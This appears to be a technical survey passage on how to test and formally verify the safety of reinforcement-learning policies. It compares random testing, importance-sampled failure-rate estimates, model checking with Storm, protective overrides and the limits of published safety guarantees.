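A grid can prove safety only if the tester knows how much the outcome can change between grid points. Suppose the tester records how close each rollout comes to an obstacle, and moving the start by 1 centimetre changes that distance by at most 3 centimetres. If the tested starts lie on a line 2 centimetres apart, every start between them is within 1 centimetre of a tested one. If every tested rollout stays more than 3 centimetres from the obstacle, no rollout from a start in between can hit it. Neural-network policies seldom come with such a limit, because a tiny change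 in the start can make a car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right.

Testing each starting state once can also miss failures that happen only by chance. If a start leads to failure one time in ten, the tester needs 29 runs from it to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Repeating every test that many times would lengthen the MountainCar tests from 12 minutes to five and a half hours. Betten and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a test as a starting state plus a key that fixes all the simulator's randomness. This makes each test repeatable, but a grid with one key per state covers only one of the many ways a run from that state could go.

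### What clean random tests show

Random testing can't prove that a policy never fails, but it can limit how often the policy fails. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random rollouts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean rollouts, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails less than about 3 per cent of the time. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

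This is a weak guarantee for rare failures. The median humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell once in 110,000 episodes. Showing that a policy is at least that reliable takes about 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more episodes than the policy was trained on. They also tested 50 versions of a humanoid policy at random, and 36 never failed, so the tests could not rank those 36.

The number of rollouts required also depends on the formula. Many statistical certificates rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any average of numbers between 0 and 1. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 15,000 clean rollouts with Hoeffding's inequality, but 299 with the calculation above.

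The rollouts must also come from the distribution that the claim is about, and they must play no part in choosing the policy. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) sets both conditions for its own certificate, requiring starting states that are drawn independently from a stated distribution and are independent of training and model selection. A developer can easily break the second condition by accident. If 50 policies each fail 3 per cent of the time and the developer runs each one 100 times, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one will have no failures. The developer may then keep that policy because of its record, although its true failure rate is still 3 per cent.

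### Why clean ranked rollouts give no such limit

The 3/n calculation doesn't work for starting states picked by rank. Suppose a tester scores 10,000 starting states, runs the 100 riskiest in a deterministic simulator and sees no failures. The failure rate over all 10,000 could still be anything from 0 to 99 per cent, because the other 9,900 were not run.

Finding no violations doesn't show that the critic's ranking is roughly right, because a critic that had learned nothing would produce the same result if failures were rare. Most testers would still feel reassured, because they already assume that it is. If the ranking were perfect, a single clean rollout from the top seed would prove that all 10,000 states are safe.

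Sampling at random within the top group bounds the failure rate only for that group. If 100 random draws from the riskiest 1 per cent of starts produce no violations, the policy probably fails less than 3 per cent of the time from those starts, so they contribute at most 0.03 percentage points to p, but the other 99 per cent of starts remain untested.

A tester who wants an upper limit on p must therefore use part of the budget on rollouts from random starting states. If 20 of 100 rollouts start from random states and none of them produces a violation, the limit is 14 per cent. The other 80 rollouts don't lower this limit, though they may be the best way to find a failure.

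### Correcting for guided sampling

Guided rollouts can contribute to an estimate of p if the tester knows how likely each start was to be picked. Let µ(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the search picks it, and f(x) the chance that it leads to failure. Then

p = Σₓ µ(x) f(x) = Σₓ q(x) × [µ(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the starts that the search picks, with each failure multiplied by the weight µ(x)/q(x). If the search picks a start ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

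Suppose a tester spends half of 100 rollouts on the riskiest 1 per cent of starting states and half on the rest. Each failure in the risky group has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in the other group 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the risky group produces 15 failures and the other group none, the estimated failure rate is 15 × 0.02/100, or 0.3 per cent. A single failure in the other group would raise it to 2.3 per cent. Such estimates can therefore look low and stable until a failure occurs in a region that the search rarely samples.

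The formula is valid only if q(x) is above zero for every start that can occur and can fail. Selecting only the top N starts breaks this condition, because q(x) is zero for every other start. The weighted sum then includes only the selected starts' contribution to the failure rate p, so it is a lower bound on p rather than an estimate.

Uesato and colleagues also prove that the estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to µ(x)√f(x), which minimizes the variance of one weighted outcome, Σₓ µ(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p². If two starts are equally likely under µ and one is four times as risky, it should be picked twice as often. The best strategy for finding one failure, by contrast, is to run the riskiest start every time.

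Their procedure puts the rule into practice, with the failure predictor's estimate f̂ in place of f:

1. Draw a start x from µ.
2. Keep it with probability √f̂(x), or else draw again.
3. Run the policy from x. If it fails, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After T rollouts, divide the total by T and multiply by the average of √f̂ over a large random set of starts.

The last step needs no simulation. If the predictor tends to overestimate risk, replacing the square root with a higher power may work better. A lower power suits a predictor that underestimates risk.

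Underestimates are the more dangerous error. If f̂(x) is one in 100 million for a start that always fails, step 2 keeps that start only once in 10,000 draws. Most searches will never simulate from that start, so their estimated rate will be too low. A search that does simulate from it will add 10,000 to the total.

### Failure-rate estimates against reference runs

To check their estimates, Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates with very large random samples of 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. This gave the driving rate to within about 5 per cent and the humanoid rate to within about 20 per cent. A separate set of 8 million humanoid episodes took 231 days of processor time, so 20 million would take about 580 days at the same speed.

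The team then counted how many rollouts each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

| Task | Guided estimate | Random testing | Gain | Gain in finding a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | 15 | 198 |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34 | 3,100 |

The figure for random testing on the humanoid is about what theory predicts. A random sample reaches this accuracy when it contains about five failures on average. At one failure per 110,000 episodes, that takes roughly 520,000 episodes.

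Ranking starting states by risk helps much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure. For the median humanoid, the guided search found a fall after 33 rollouts but needed about 450 times as many to estimate how often the humanoid falls. The estimate takes more rollouts because it has to sample all the dangerous regions in proportion, while a single region is enough to find a counterexample.

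Uesato and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the estimates shows good coverage, since missing a type of failure would make the results vary widely. The reference runs support this only loosely. An estimator that never reached half of the failures would settle around p/2, which is still within a factor of three of p, and the tester could not detect the error without a reference run.

### Model checking as an exhaustive check of a smaller model

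Another way to test exhaustively is to check a finite model of the policy and its environment. A model checker examines every path through the model, so it leaves no gaps between tested points and doesn't need repeated runs to cover chance outcomes. How far its results apply depends on how well the model matches the actual policy and environment.

Le and colleagues build their model, a graph whose nodes are clusters of similar recorded states, with a method called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization). The edges carry the observed frequencies of moving from one cluster to another under the policy. A node counts as unsafe if the risk critic's score for it passes a threshold. Storm, a widely used probabilistic model checker, then tests the rule

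P≥p [ ¬unsafe U goal ],

which requires the policy to reach the goal without entering an unsafe node, with probability at least p (here a required level, not a failure rate). If the rule doesn't hold, Storm returns a path that breaks it. In Navigation2, one such path goes from the start to a node just left of the danger area and then east into it.

Storm found between 5 and 11 violations in each task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. The comparison is uneven because the search counts flagged states from up to 100 rollouts, while Storm counts paths between clusters, and a small graph may not contain 94 distinct paths to a violation.

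Le and colleagues say that a violation found by Storm proves that the policy is unsafe, but the proof holds only for the graph. If one cluster includes states on both sides of a thin wall, the graph contains a path through the wall that no rollout could follow. The unsafe labels also come from a learned critic. Storm's paths therefore need to be confirmed in the simulator, just as the flags from the search do.

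The choice of clustering method alone can change the verdict. When the team replaced CAPS with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, Storm found only 2 violations in Navigation2 and none in Maze or insulin dosing, although the policies were the same and the numbers of clusters were similar. They traced the difference to how often a cluster's action matched the policy's own:

| Task | CAPS | k-means |
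|---|---|---|
| Navigation2 | 83% | 60% |
| Maze | 51% | 36% |
| Insulin dosing | 37% | 25% |

CAPS is clearly better, but even its dosing graph shows the wrong action in nearly two thirds of the clusters. If a search of such a graph found no violations, that result would mostly apply to a policy that nobody intends to use.

### Testing a policy with a protective override

Le and colleagues also tested the policies with a shield, which lets a backup policy choose the action when the critic's score for the original policy's choice passes a threshold. They trained the backup to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that seeks out danger. This discourages some bad actions, but an action can differ from the adversary's and still be unsafe.

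| Task | Storm, no override | Storm, with override | Search, no override | Search, with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5–11 | 0 | 94 | 63 |
| Navigation2 | 5–11 | 0 | 86 | 57 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the override can make an unsafe policy pass the formal check by mistake, so the search is still necessary. This would follow if some of the 63 and 57 flags were real collisions, but if all of them were false alarms, Storm's clean result would be correct. Counting the collisions would show which is true, but the published results include only the number of flags.

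The numbers are harder to interpret because a high score from the same critic both triggers the override and counts as a violation in the search. If the critic gives a dangerous state a low score, the override won't act and the search won't record a violation. The fall of about a third in both tasks therefore shows that the override lowers the critic's scores, as it was built to do, but is much weaker evidence that the policy collides less often.

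The critic could also overestimate the remaining danger, because it estimates future cost as if the original policy stayed in control and doesn't account for later corrections by the override. To evaluate an override fairly, a tester needs a measure of harm that the override doesn't use. The simplest is the safety rule.

### A guarantee that leaves out the budget

Le and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee for Storm and the search combined. It has the "probably approximately correct" form common in learning theory, and it rests on three assumptions:

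- **Sound abstraction.** Every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster marked as high-risk.
- **Accurate critic.** The critic's score is within εᵣ of the true risk for every state and action.
- **Reliable uncertainty.** The encoders give high uncertainty to states and actions unlike the dataset, except with probability at most δ.

The theorem states that the probability that some unsafe trajectory exists and goes undetected is at most δ.

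The proof has two cases. If an unsafe trajectory is in the graph, the first assumption guarantees that Storm detects it. If the trajectory comes from a region missing from the graph, the encoders give that region high uncertainty with probability at least 1 − δ, so the search explores it and the accurate critic flags at least one risky step.

The bound doesn't depend on N or L. It is the same after one rollout of one step as after a million long ones, so a tester can't use it to work out how much protection a given budget provides. The argument for the bound also doesn't justify its claim that the search will explore any region with high uncertainty. The algorithm picks its seeds by risk from states already in the dataset, and nothing makes it visit every unfamiliar region before the budget runs out.

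The critic step is also incomplete. A score within εᵣ of the true risk is guaranteed to pass the threshold only if the true risk exceeds the threshold by more than εᵣ, and the theorem doesn't require this.

The first assumption has a deeper problem. It already places every unsafe trajectory in the graph or in a marked cluster, where Storm will detect it according to the proof, so the search has nothing left to find. If even one of the 63 flags in the overridden Maze policy was a real failure, Storm missed it and the assumption was false in the paper's own experiment.

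A bound that reflects the budget is easy to write down, though its inputs are hard to know. Suppose each seed has at least a chance β of landing in the unsafe region, independently of the others, and a rollout from there fails within L steps with probability at least F(L). Then

P(all N rollouts are clean) ≤ (1 − β F(L))ᴺ.

With β = 1 per cent and F(L) = 0.5, the chance of missing the problem is at most 61 per cent after 100 rollouts and 0.7 per cent after 1,000. A good ranking raises β, and a longer depth limit raises F(L).

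Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use a guarantee that does depend on the amount of testing. They fit a "barrier certificate", a function that marks out a region of states as safe, to N sampled trajectories. If the function has m adjustable parameters and k of the trajectories break the rule, they limit the probability of a violation to

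ε = (1/N) × [ k + m − 1 + √(2(k + m − 1) ln(1/δ)) ],

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With k = 0, ten times as many trajectories cut the limit to a tenth. The printed formula seems to have lost a term, because with one parameter and no violations it gives a limit of 0, whereas N clean tests can only justify about 3/N.

They fit a cautious and a generous certificate, then train the policy further on states where the two disagree. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the limits narrowed from 0.11 and 0.41 to 0.09 and 0.18. Part of that narrowing comes from improving the policy rather than from learning more about the old one.

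### Ranking states while covering all of them

Importance-driven testing also directs testing towards states where two bounds differ, but it computes those bounds exactly for every state in a model. The bounds are the highest and lowest probabilities of staying safe, over all the policies that agree with the decisions checked so far. Pranger and colleagues also rank states by how much the choice of action there affects safety.

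Suppose a policy must stay safe with probability at least 0.95. In some state, braking gives a probability of staying safe between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on later decisions, and accelerating gives one between 0.30 and 0.40. Before the test, the bounds for this state are 0.30 and 0.99, so it could be safe or a failure. If the policy brakes, the lower bound rises to 0.96, which proves the state safe whatever the policy does later. If it accelerates, the upper bound falls to 0.40, which proves the state is a failure.

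Each answer also tightens the bounds on earlier states that lead to this one, so the method can produce a verdict for states where it never queried the policy. It stops when the bounds nearly meet at every state. They must meet eventually, because only one policy remains possible once every decision is known.

In a grid world with 196 states, 33 decisions were enough to prove 145 states safe and 51 unsafe. Picking decisions at random took nearly all 196. In a drone task with 25,517 states, ranking cut the total time from about 30 minutes to 4.5 minutes.

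The drone results also show that a count of failed tests can be a poor measure of a policy's faults. With moderately strong wind, importance-driven testing found exactly 15 states where the policy was unsafe but a better policy would have been safe. Random testing with 50,000 queries recorded 613 failed tests for the same policy. Most of these failures must have come from states that no policy could survive, or from chance failures in states where the policy met the 95 per cent standard.

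Consulting the policy took only about 0.02 seconds of those 4.5 minutes, so a tester could look up the policy's action in all 25,517 states and analyse the result once. Ranking the decisions is more valuable when observing each one takes a lot of time or money, for example because it requires a physical test.

For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This approach needed up to five times fewer tests and reduced the running time from 127 to 86 minutes, but it lost the guarantee that exhaustive testing provides. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe, testing five of them misses it 80 per cent of the time, and the method then labels the whole group safe.

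### Building everything the policy can reach

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that starts at the initial state, looks up the policy's action and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices, from which Storm calculates the chance of failure without sampling. The search needs no depth limit because the calculation can cover runs of any length.

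The table includes a later example from Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, where a policy schedules repairs for three bridges over 20 years.

| Task | States in full model | States in chain | Time to build and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| Crazy Climber, an Atari game | 57,344 | 8,193 | 3 minutes |
| Bridge repair | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
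| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | check failed after 110 minutes of building |

How much smaller the chain is than the full model depends on how many states random events can reach under the policy. The taxi's policy limits it to 3 per cent of the possible states. In collision avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, and the policy rules out none of the 100³ possible arrangements of the three on a 10 × 10 grid. The chain still has only a quarter as many transitions as the full model, which made it small enough for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory to handle. But the number of arrangements grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, so doubling the width would multiply it by 64.

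For rare events, exact calculation can take far less computation than sampling. Under the bridge policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails is 3.55 per cent, so random testing would find a failure after about 28 rollouts on average. The probability that the policy ever uses up its budget is 1.17 in a million. Random testing would need about 855,000 rollouts on average to find one case, whereas COOL-MC calculated this probability in under a minute.

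These figures are exact only for the model, and Gross warns that its transition probabilities and deterioration rates are artificial. Users must write out the environment in a formal language, with discrete states and actions, and the tool cannot handle a policy with memory. Another recent application, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), uses a hospital model small enough for Storm to check without building a chain first.

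If the probabilities are unknown, the tester has to estimate them, so the answer is statistical, not exact. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping a learning agent safe, estimates them by counting how often each action led to each next state. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if every action has been tried often enough in every state. It too applies model checking only where the numbers of states and actions are manageable.

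No current method offers the same completeness for a system like the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested. Even a crude model with two values for each of its 67 observations would have about 1.5 × 10²⁰ states. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that the most mature tools analyse one decision at a time. Such a tool can prove that a robot never drives forward for any sensor reading close to "obstacle ahead", including readings that a grid would miss. But a policy can make an acceptable choice at every step and still reach a dangerous state. Tools that follow the policy over many steps have to overestimate the set of states it could reach. Marzari and colleagues explain that this overestimate grows with the number of steps, until it may be too imprecise to prove anything.
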